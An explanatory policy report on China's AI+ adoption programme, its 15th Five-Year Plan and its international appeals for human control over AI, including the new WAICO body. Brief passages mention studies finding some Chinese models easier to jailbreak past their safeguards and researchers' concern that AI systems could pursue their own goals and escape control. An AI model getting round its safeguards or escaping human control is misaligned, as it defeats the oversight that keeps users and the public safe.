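# China's drive for faster, self-reliant AI and its international calls for caution

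## What is the apparent conflict, and who makes Chinese AI policy?

China has a national programme, usually called the AI+ initiative, to spread artificial intelligence (AI) through its economy, society and government. Since 2023 it has also asked other countries to develop the technology with care. Both positions come from China's top leadership. In August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, opened the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai, by calling on all countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by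 Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

Xi treats the two positions as compatible. In the same speech, he praised the AI+ initiative and likened AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Whether he is right depends on what caution means, and Chinese officials mean more than one thing by it.

China's calls for caution are often about using AI safely. The State Council's AI+ text includes a clause on this, which lists hazards (opaque models, false outputs, biased algorithms) and calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. A hospital that checks an AI diagnosis before acting on it is cautious in this sense. Such checks take time and may delay a product, but a government can pursue both safe use and fast adoption.

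Caution can also mean state control, above all over what AI systems tell people. Chinese technical standards from March 2025, which Alex Colville examined in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Colville concluded that political control comes first in the Chinese idea of AI safety. Such control does not have to slow AI adoption. In their introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that Xi sees AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

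The remaining meaning is a deliberate limit on how fast developers build more capable models. This is the only meaning that clearly conflicts with acceleration. Someone who thinks that capabilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them could read Xi's phrase about human control as an argument for such a limit, but the measures Xi attached to it were laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The apparent conflict therefore depends on whether a policy that promotes adoption, domestic chips and computing capacity leaves room to hold back the most advanced models for safety reasons.

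### Building models and using them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Deployment is everything after training, when people and firms use the finished model. Frontier development is training at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A slowdown, as discussed here, would limit frontier development but not the use of finished models.

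Both activities need compute (computing capacity). By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating one token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ for this model, so training it uses as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens. A country that paused training could keep using its existing models for years and would have more chips free to run them.

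Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, make the separation easier. Chinese texts usually call these models "open source". Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that no province could afford to train frontier models from scratch, while free models let localities build their own applications at a fraction of the cost. But a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, which makes it harder to hold a capability back. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by the Stanford-hosted forum DigiChina, that this risk and the cost of giving models away both grow as the models become more powerful. Xi reaffirmed his support for open source despite these concerns.

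China could in principle meet its adoption targets without racing at the frontier, but the AI+ initiative covers more than adoption. In it, the State Council also called for stronger basic models, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are useful for frontier training as well as deployment.

### Which documents bind and which only signal

The Communist Party sets political direction. Its inner leadership is the Politburo and the smaller Politburo Standing Committee, and its commissions on subjects such as cyberspace, science and the economy rank above the ministries. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's guide to this bureaucracy, describes a rough division of labour in which the Party bodies set direction and give approval, the State Council issues the big development plans, and the ministries and agencies below write nearly all of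 the regulations.

Chinese law has a hierarchy, which the legal scholar Jamie Horsley describes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by State Council regulations, then the rules of ministries and local governments. The Legislation Law governs how officials make all of these. It does not cover lesser directives, called "red-headed" documents after their letterhead. American businesses in China estimate that there are millions of them. These documents skip the formal rulemaking procedure, but officials and the public generally have to follow them.

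China has no comprehensive AI law. As Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains, most of the binding rules cover particular technologies, and the draft AI laws in circulation are scholars' proposals without legal effect. The texts that matter most for AI are roughly as follows.

| Text | Issuer | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry-level rules | Internet regulator with other ministries | Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Bind companies |
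| State Council opinions | State Council | AI+ initiative (2025) | Direct ministries and provinces; create no new offences for companies |
| Five-year plan | Party leadership proposes, legislature approves | 15th plan (2026–2030) | Sets priorities for the whole state |
| Technical framework | Bodies under the internet regulator | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary, but a source for later standards |
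| Leader's speech | Party centre | Xi in Shanghai (2026) | Signals priorities |

A text without legal force can still influence how a great deal of money is spent. *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, from the technology news site OODA Loop, describes State Council opinions as directive roadmaps that ministries, enterprises and research institutions are expected to follow. That description is probably too simple, because the wording of such documents varies by design. In *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025) gathered 337,056 central directives from 1949 to 2023 and sorted their paragraphs by the signal each sends to local officials. A paragraph may forbid, authorise or command something, urge officials to find flexible means, or be ambiguous. The scheme builds on the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang's account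 of "directed improvisation", in which the centre sets the direction and local governments work out the details.

The categories fit the AI+ initiative well, although the corpus ends before it. Much of the initiative's text uses verbs like "encourage", "support" and "explore", which authorise action more than they require it. The numerical targets are firmer, though the State Council named no penalty for missing them. It told every region and department to adapt the work to local conditions and to ensure "tangible results".

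Ministries then turn the general text into narrower plans. One of these, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, cites the State Council's opinions as its basis and adds its own 2027 goals, including 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical uses of AI in factories. Provinces do much the same. Liaoning, in the north-east, responded to the AI+ campaign by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan. In July 2025 they described AI+ as a "policy meme", a rallying cry without a plan of action. This description was fair at the time, but the State Council supplied targets and a coordinating agency about a month later.

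Local officials have strong reasons to respond because they want investment and their superiors judge them on results. Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), says local governments raced to build data centres to hit national performance indicators, often with little regard for demand or the power grid. The five-year plan itself works mostly by emphasising priorities. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the same forum, calls such plans high-level guidance, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one.

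### The main bodies

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, coordinates the AI+ initiative and has a large say over computing infrastructure. According to Sheehan, the leadership also asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though nobody announced this role and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. One visible sign of the role is that the NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence.

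The first signatory was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It writes and enforces most binding AI rules and runs the registration and testing system for public AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. For years its main concern was political content. Sheehan finds that over roughly the past two years it has also begun to address other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control, so Colville's 2025 account is now somewhat dated.

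The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry, and its institutes set standards and test products. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy through its arms control department. Sheehan observes that the officials best placed to talk to foreigners often hold little power at home. The conflict may partly reflect a split between diplomats who urge caution and planners who push for speed, but that can't be the only cause, because Xi himself argued for both in one speech.

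### Anquan, controllability, and "development and security"

Some of the difficulty lies in the vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which is protection from accidents, and security, which is protection from deliberate harm, so translators have to choose. In Shanghai, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text uses "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's translation of Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses "safety". An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document may picture a system that escapes its operators, when the author may have been thinking of hackers, forbidden opinions, or all three.

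"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) can also mean several things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's summary of a leadership meeting on AI, uses the word in two senses. Xi asked for an "autonomously controllable" base of chips and software, meaning one that foreigners cannot cut off, and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The first demand is a reason to build faster, whatever the second implies.

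Arcesati also noted that the Shanghai speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI. But she thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry, as many safety researchers abroad do, about AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

Officials reconcile growth and *anquan* with a formula, "coordinate development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*, 统筹发展和安全). The idea dates from April 2014, when Xi addressed the first meeting of a new national security commission. In the official English of Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. But the Party had put growth first for decades, and according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security*, the five-year plan of 2016 still did so. That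 changed in October 2020, when the Party's Central Committee wrote the formula into its guidelines for the next plan. Two months later, in a speech published in English as *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023), Xi called the two goals equally important. He also gave "the highest priority" to political security, meaning the security of the state's power and political system.

The formula is still in force. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin (2026), wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that the 15th Five-Year Plan treats it as a binding principle, and he compared development and security to two wings of one body. But the formula includes no rule for cases where the two conflict. Singer and Sheehan argue that in practice the balance has shifted with the leadership's confidence. They say the leadership tightened control when it believed China was technologically strong,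 as in 2020–2022, and loosened the rules when ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. During the looser period, Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, titled an analysis of the new AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

On that reading, a slowdown would itself be a security risk. Chen's description of technological rivalry between great powers as "close-quarters combat" suggests the same. But if the leadership came to believe that a frontier model might escape control and endanger the Party's hold on power, the same ranking of priorities would favour restraint.

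## What has China asked other countries to be careful about?

China also pairs development with security in its appeals to other governments. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that October, asked all countries to put "equal emphasis" on the two. China followed it with the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), several statements at the United Nations (UN) and Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026. The warnings in these texts mostly concern misuse of AI, loss of human control over it and unequal access to it. In the three main texts (the Initiative, the Action Plan and the speech), China did not ask anyone to train models more slowly.

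### The warnings, from 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the ban on biological weapons.

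Most of the dangers China listed in the Initiative are ways people might misuse AI. They might use it to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in another country's politics or steal personal data, and terrorists or organised criminals might also use it. China also warned against discrimination by ethnicity, nationality or gender. It said that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws, which reflects its long-standing concern with sovereignty.

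China asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also proposed tests based on levels of risk, with different rules for different classes of system.

The word "prudent" occurs once in the Initiative, where China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to researching, developing and using military AI. China does not extend this request to civilian models. Its only other call for patience is about the rules themselves. It wants countries to build up their AI laws "gradually" and to take "a gradual approach" to international governance, so that they can reach consensus along the way.

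By July 2025 the emphasis had moved towards growth. At that year's World AI Conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The conference published the 13-point Action Plan the same day. The plan calls on governments, companies and others to develop digital infrastructure faster, explore "cutting-edge innovations" and spread AI worldwide (point 1). It also encourages "bold experimentation" (point 2) and calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres (point 4).

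Safety is the tenth item in the plan. The drafters asked for timely risk assessments, testing systems, shared information about threats, emergency responses and ways to trace AI services to prevent abuse. They left out the Initiative's sentence on military AI and its phrase about human control, keeping only the vaguer aim of "controllability". Safety's position in the list is weak evidence of its priority. The wording is better evidence, because the drafters wrote "accelerate" and "speed up" about infrastructure and did not ask for anything in the plan to go more slowly.

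China called for human control again two months later at the UN. On 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that countries urgently needed to agree on how to govern fast-developing AI technology, according to the ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). He also urged them to keep AI under human control and to prevent the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, according to *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* (2025), a report on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's news page. A focus on weapons is natural in the Security Council, but it also fits the Initiative's request for prudence in military AI.

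A day later, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma welcomed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 with all 193 member states represented, according to Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither body can restrain a developer, and the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) argues that UN initiatives of this kind cannot produce binding regulation. He sees no discussion there of an AI treaty.

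China also submitted a position paper on cyber governance to the UN's forum on information security in July 2026. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 discusses it in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS. By his account, China promoted "cyber sovereignty" and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies, which in practice means deference to state control of information. The position paper focuses more on the danger of outside interference than on the danger of an AI system escaping its operators.

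Xi's speech in Shanghai came ten days after the Geneva session. He began with four questions that he said humanity must answer: how people can get along with thinking machines, how they can ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how adaptive governance can deal with the ethical challenges of technology, and how AI can benefit everyone when the divide keeps widening. None of them is about how fast AI should develop. They are the source of the "questions of the era" that other Chinese documents of 2026 cite. The Party-run newspaper Global Times used almost the same phrase in a headline the next day, *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026).

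Xi put more weight on controlling AI than the Action Plan had. He warned of abuse and loss of control, and said that AI could also undermine the diversity of the world's civilisations and that unequal access could create "new historical injustice". Because AI's progress was "staggering", he said, oversight should be precise and effective, and countries should keep refining their measures against loss of control.

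| Text | Dangers named | Main requests, and to whom | On pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Disinformation, foreign interference, terrorist and criminal use, data theft, bias | All countries: risk-based testing, open-source sharing. Developers: human control. Major powers above all: prudence in military AI | A gradual approach to rules |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse, poor data security, bias, energy use | All parties: build, adopt and test AI. Leading AI countries: help poorer ones | Faster infrastructure and technical standards |
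| Ma at the UN, September 2025 | AI outside human control, autonomous weapons | All states: agree on global governance | Agreement is urgent |
| Xi, July 2026 | Abuse, loss of control, cultural erosion, a widening divide | All countries: laws, monitoring, emergency response, openness | A global framework "at an early date" |

### Does China ask anyone to slow down?

China's three main texts do not ask other countries to slow AI development, since they name nothing to hold back, such as the size of training runs or the date of the next model. Most of what China wrote about speed concerns rules. In 2023 it wanted governance to develop gradually, but by 2026 Xi wanted a global framework early. In November 2026 a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Global AI governance depends on action"), went further, arguing that cooperation on governance can neither wait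 nor be slow because the rules lag well behind the technology. China asked only for faster rules, although slowing the technology could also narrow that gap.

Some of the wording could still support restraint. The sentence on military AI covers research and development as well as use, so it is a request to hold back before a system exists. It may also apply to civilian AI, since the same general-purpose model can serve an army and a hospital, but China did not draw that conclusion in any of the main texts.

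In the Initiative, China asked developers to *ensure* that AI always remains under human control, and it treated the security of society as a premise of AI development. Read literally, this would mean that a developer who could not guarantee control over its next model should not build it. Anyone who wants a slowdown could cite this request to Beijing. But China did not explain how to test for control, who would judge the result or what should happen if a model failed, so almost any developer could claim to comply.

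The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, issued in July 2026, addressed frontier models more directly. It called on countries to strengthen safeguards for these models, according to *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex. This is the most specific wording on frontier models in China's appeals. Safeguards might include tests that delay a release, but a developer can also add them without slowing training. A chair's statement is also a weak instrument, because the host issues it and the attending governments do not sign it.

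The Action Plan also calls for avoiding "redundant investment and resource waste". This appears in a passage about sharing open-source resources, where the concern is efficiency rather than limiting the build-out of AI. A country could follow this advice by pooling its compute and so train a larger model sooner.

China's appeals therefore concern control, misuse and access, although a strict reading of "human control" could lead to a slowdown. The lack of a call to slow down is also weaker evidence of China's position than a refusal would be. China writes these texts to win broad support, especially from countries that have little AI and want more of it, and such a call would have little appeal to them. Beijing's replies to American slowdown proposals in 2026 are more direct evidence.

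### Openness, aid and trade barriers

China's appeals for caution come with demands that would spread AI further and, in some cases, speed it up. Its most consistent demand is an end to foreign restrictions on technology. The Initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. The Action Plan asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Xi urged them in 2026 to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. None of these passages names the United States or chips, but American export controls are the obvious target.

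If Washington met this demand, Chinese developers could buy more and better chips. The only kind of slowdown China discusses in these texts is the kind other countries impose on it, which it wants to end. In the Initiative, China also argues on principle that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". A limit that let the current leaders keep their lead would be hard to reconcile with this principle.

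China also wants open technology. In 2023 it called for countries to share AI under open-source terms, and in 2025 it proposed cross-border open-source communities. This is hard to reconcile with strict control, because an open release cannot be undone. The Action Plan partly addresses the problem by calling for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and limiting the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. It does not define "sensitive", so the exception could cover a dangerous model or almost nothing.

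The last of these demands is help for developing countries. The Action Plan asked the leading AI countries to build infrastructure, joint laboratories and shared data sets with poorer countries, and to train their people. It also suggested that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, so that developers would not have to repeat the same tests in each market. In Shanghai, Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

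China has commercial reasons to make these offers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and another contributor to the CEIAS collection, argues that Beijing wants open-weight Chinese models to become the global default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than small differences in benchmark scores. The concern about access may still be sincere, but China gains influence and customers from this part of its appeal, whereas it would lose some of both in a slowdown.

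### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The main institution to result from these appeals is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li proposed it in July 2025, and Xi took the idea to the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The foreign ministry's account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

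WAICO is nevertheless outside the UN system, as Caixin Global noted in *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is a change from 2023, when China said in the Initiative that it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing, and one of WAICO's formal functions is to bring its work closer to the UN's.

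The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia and most members of ASEAN. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, the state broadcaster's news service reported in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Cao and Sun reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The United States is not a founding member. Magliveras expects that the European Union will never be interested because it already has its own AI law.

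The agreement has been signed but takes effect only once three countries have ratified it. On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), China's legislature, voted to ratify it, making China the first country to do so. Magliveras sees a risk in this low threshold, because WAICO could begin work with three members and a quorum of two, and would then hardly be an international organisation.

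He also sets out its powers article by article. WAICO has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of member states that makes the decisions. The Council can decide only when two-thirds of the members are present. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratified, a quorum would be 26 countries, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could then carry a decision. Fewer would be needed if some countries abstained. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

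Most of WAICO's functions are meant to spread AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build members' skills, encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem, and work with other international bodies. The function closest to regulation is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras describes no function that involves inspecting developers, licensing training runs or punishing breaches.

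WAICO's members could in theory use their shared strategies to agree on a cap on AI development, and Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. But a cap would not bind American developers, and a member could leave with one year's notice. WAICO's remit is also civilian, so it excludes the military research and development for which China asked for prudence in 2023.

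Two contributors to the CEIAS collection expect other effects. Caster thinks WAICO will help make China's approach to governance seem normal by training officials and promoting standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mainly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks its founders treat AI safety and governance largely as a matter of getting capabilities to states that lack them. But she also thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing as leading Chinese models spread to more countries. Studies have found some of these models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones.

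## What do the AI+ initiative and the new five-year plan require?

China's domestic plans for AI contain numbers and deadlines that its international appeals lack. Almost all the numbers concern the use of AI. The State Council set the pattern in its AI+ opinions of August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, repeats much of the wording.

### Six fields of use

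The State Council wants AI in six fields. In science, it asks researchers to build large models for their disciplines and share datasets, so that discoveries come sooner and reach the market faster. In industry, it wants AI at every stage from design to operation, and on farms in plant breeding, drones and machinery. Consumption covers AI phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables, as well as companionship apps. "People's livelihoods" includes virtual teachers, health assistants and emotional comfort for the lonely. Governance covers city management, government services, disaster prevention, policing and control of the internet. The sixth field, global cooperation, mostly repeats the positions China takes abroad.

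The State Council usually uses the verb "accelerate" in these passages, but its wording is more careful for some sensitive settings. It wants officials to bring AI into government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion", and it wants AI-assisted diagnosis to spread in an orderly way too. It attached no similar caution about pace to the training of models.

Eight supporting measures follow, covering models, data, compute, applications, open source, talent, regulation and security. The State Council wants publicly funded projects to release copyrighted content lawfully, which would give developers more training data. It encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work, and companies to use stock options to keep AI staff. It also calls for "patient capital", meaning investors who can wait years for a return, and for systems of "fault tolerance", which in Chinese administration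 usually protect people who try something in good faith and fail.

The measure on models includes better capability tests, whose stated purpose is to help developers improve the models. A separate measure covers the security assessments and filing required of public AI services.

### What does "penetration" measure?

In CSET's translation, the initiative's two headline numbers, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, apply to "new generation" smart devices and AI agents. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government carries on its English website, reports the same. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*, a reprinted South China Morning Post report, described the second number as a target of integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, but the initiative's text does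 not support reading it as a share of the economy or of the population.

The State Council did not say what the percentages are percentages of, give a starting figure or name anyone to do the measuring. For phones, penetration could mean the share of new phones with AI functions or the share of all phones in use, and the two can differ widely. If people replace their phones every four years and AI phones make up 0%, 10%, 40% and 70% of sales in four successive years, penetration in the fourth year is 70% by sales. Among phones in use, it is 30%, the average of the four years.

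Agents are harder to count because they are software, and a company can start a thousand of them and delete them within hours. Possible measures include the share of firms that use an agent, the share of workers who do, and the share of programs that contain one. Chinese experts were still debating the unit in July 2026, when the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) published the views of an expert named Zheng. He preferred a count of active agents (DAA) to a count of tokens because heavy token use may produce little of value, but neither count gives a percentage.

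Arcesati concludes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the figures are aspirations and signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. The five-year plan supports her reading. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 headline indicators, and AI penetration is not among them. The eight "binding" indicators cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. The indicator closest to AI is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government expects to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This indicator is only "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the result but does not make it an obligation.

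### How a target reaches a factory

The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, which MIIT and seven other agencies published in January 2026, are the best example of how ministries act on the initiative. In CSET's translation, the agencies want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing by 2027, along with 100 industrial datasets, 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", and the 1,000 agents and 500 typical uses already mentioned. They also want two or three Chinese firms to dominate ecosystems with global influence. The opinions do not repeat the 70% target.

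The agencies' guidance for the steel industry, for example, describes AI models that steelworks should build to monitor equipment, predict the quality of the steel, trace defects and adjust the process as it runs. Assessors rate each firm's progress with AI, and a visiting team of experts may offer help. If a steelworks belongs to a large state-owned group, the agencies encourage it to go first and to open its operations to large-scale trials. Officials can then name a successful plant as a benchmark for others to copy. Local governments can cover part of the costs of firms that follow with "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers".

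The policy brief *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* calls this method "benchmark-and-replicate". According to the brief, most adoption so far has been at state-owned firms such as Baosteel and State Grid and at industry leaders such as Huawei and the battery maker CATL. These firms have tended to use AI for single tasks, such as inspecting products by camera, and have been slower to use it in complex processes. Copying the method across thousands of smaller suppliers will probably be harder, since they have less money and data.

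The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, warns of siloed company data, tight public budgets and "performative adoption" in *Implications of the AI+ Manufacturing Initiative*. The risk of performative adoption grows when officials count agents, because unused agents still count toward the total.

Provinces write their own plans, as Liaoning did, and the agencies encourage them to fit their policies to local conditions. Arcesati finds more detailed roadmaps in the provincial and sectoral plans than in the national text. The agencies also warned against "rat race" competition, their term for involution, but set no penalty for it.

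Funding comes from several sources. The CSET translation mentions existing budgets and a national AI investment fund meant to attract outside capital. It also refers to policies for "first-instance, first-batch, and first-version" products, which support the earliest buyers of new equipment, materials and software. Banks are also lending more. Paul Triolo told DigiChina's forum that some large banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies, and that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

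Procurement steers demand towards Chinese products. In the same forum, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management described a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% discount when officials compare bids, so a Chinese bid of 100 yuan would be treated as 80 yuan. Sun argues more broadly that the state makes following its priorities the cheapest choice for firms, rather than telling them which models to build.

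The government also added AI devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The subsidies could raise penetration if officials measure it by sales, even if buyers hardly use the AI functions.

Two of the 21 items in the manufacturing opinions are about safety. The agencies call for work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data, reducing false outputs, and monitoring and reporting risks. In the item on agents, they also propose ways to register agents, verify their identity and control what they can access. These measures could delay a factory's use of an agent, but they do not address how capable the underlying model may become.

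### Progress by 2026

Official accounts of progress in early 2026 gave few figures. Premier Li Qiang delivered the annual *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) on 5 March, and the legislature approved it a week later, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). Li said that in 2025 industrial use of AI had "gathered pace" and new smart devices had kept appearing, according to CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2026). These statements don't measure China's progress towards the 70% target.

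The market-research firm IDC reported that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to use generative AI in core work such as research, customer service and marketing. Of those, more than 30% had trouble controlling the cost. IDC also reported that companies' use of tokens had grown almost twentyfold in a year. These figures suggest rapid growth among large firms, but the 60% counts any company that had begun, however little it used AI, and leading companies are not typical. The figures cannot be compared with the State Council's target, which concerns devices and agents.

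Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reported that Li promised faster use of smart devices and agents in 2026, along with large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors. He also praised Chinese open-source models. The Star adds that he stressed the need for huge computing clusters.

### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan deals with AI mainly in three chapters: the first on compute, algorithms and data, the second on AI+, and the third on regulation. The AI+ chapter closely follows the opinions of August 2025 and covers the same six fields. Like the opinions, the plan is more cautious about government offices, where it calls for large language models to spread in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner" (EUCLERA).

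In 2025 the State Council wanted to speed up breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and put the technology into practice. Under the new plan's chapter on compute, in EUCLERA's translation, the government will only study the feasibility of building such clusters, which may reflect a wish to avoid wasting money. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, reads the plan's compute policy as an effort to get more from scarce chips, partly by directing work to underused data centres and moving organisations onto shared cloud services. She cites a state-backed estimate that about 28% of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

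At a press conference during the March session, the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that output from AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The figure appears in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It equals about 7% of China's 2025 GDP of just over 140 trillion yuan, but the comparison is loose because industry output usually includes inputs bought from other firms, which GDP leaves out, and "AI-related" could cover anything from chips to cars. Because the figure is a projection, no agency has to meet it.

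### "Exploring pathways" to general AI

The plan directly addresses frontier development in one short phrase. After encouraging innovation in agents, robots and other technologies, it says China will explore paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Xinhua's English version translates the term as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which in American usage normally means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses. EUCLERA's translation has "actively exploring", but the Chinese sentence says only "explore".

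Analysts disagree about how new this is. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Concordia AI points to a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. A commenter in the online forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and need not mean AGI in the American sense. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer in DigiChina's forum, also prefers the translation "general-purpose". She notes that the term is absent from the government's work report for 2026, which suggests a longer-term interest.

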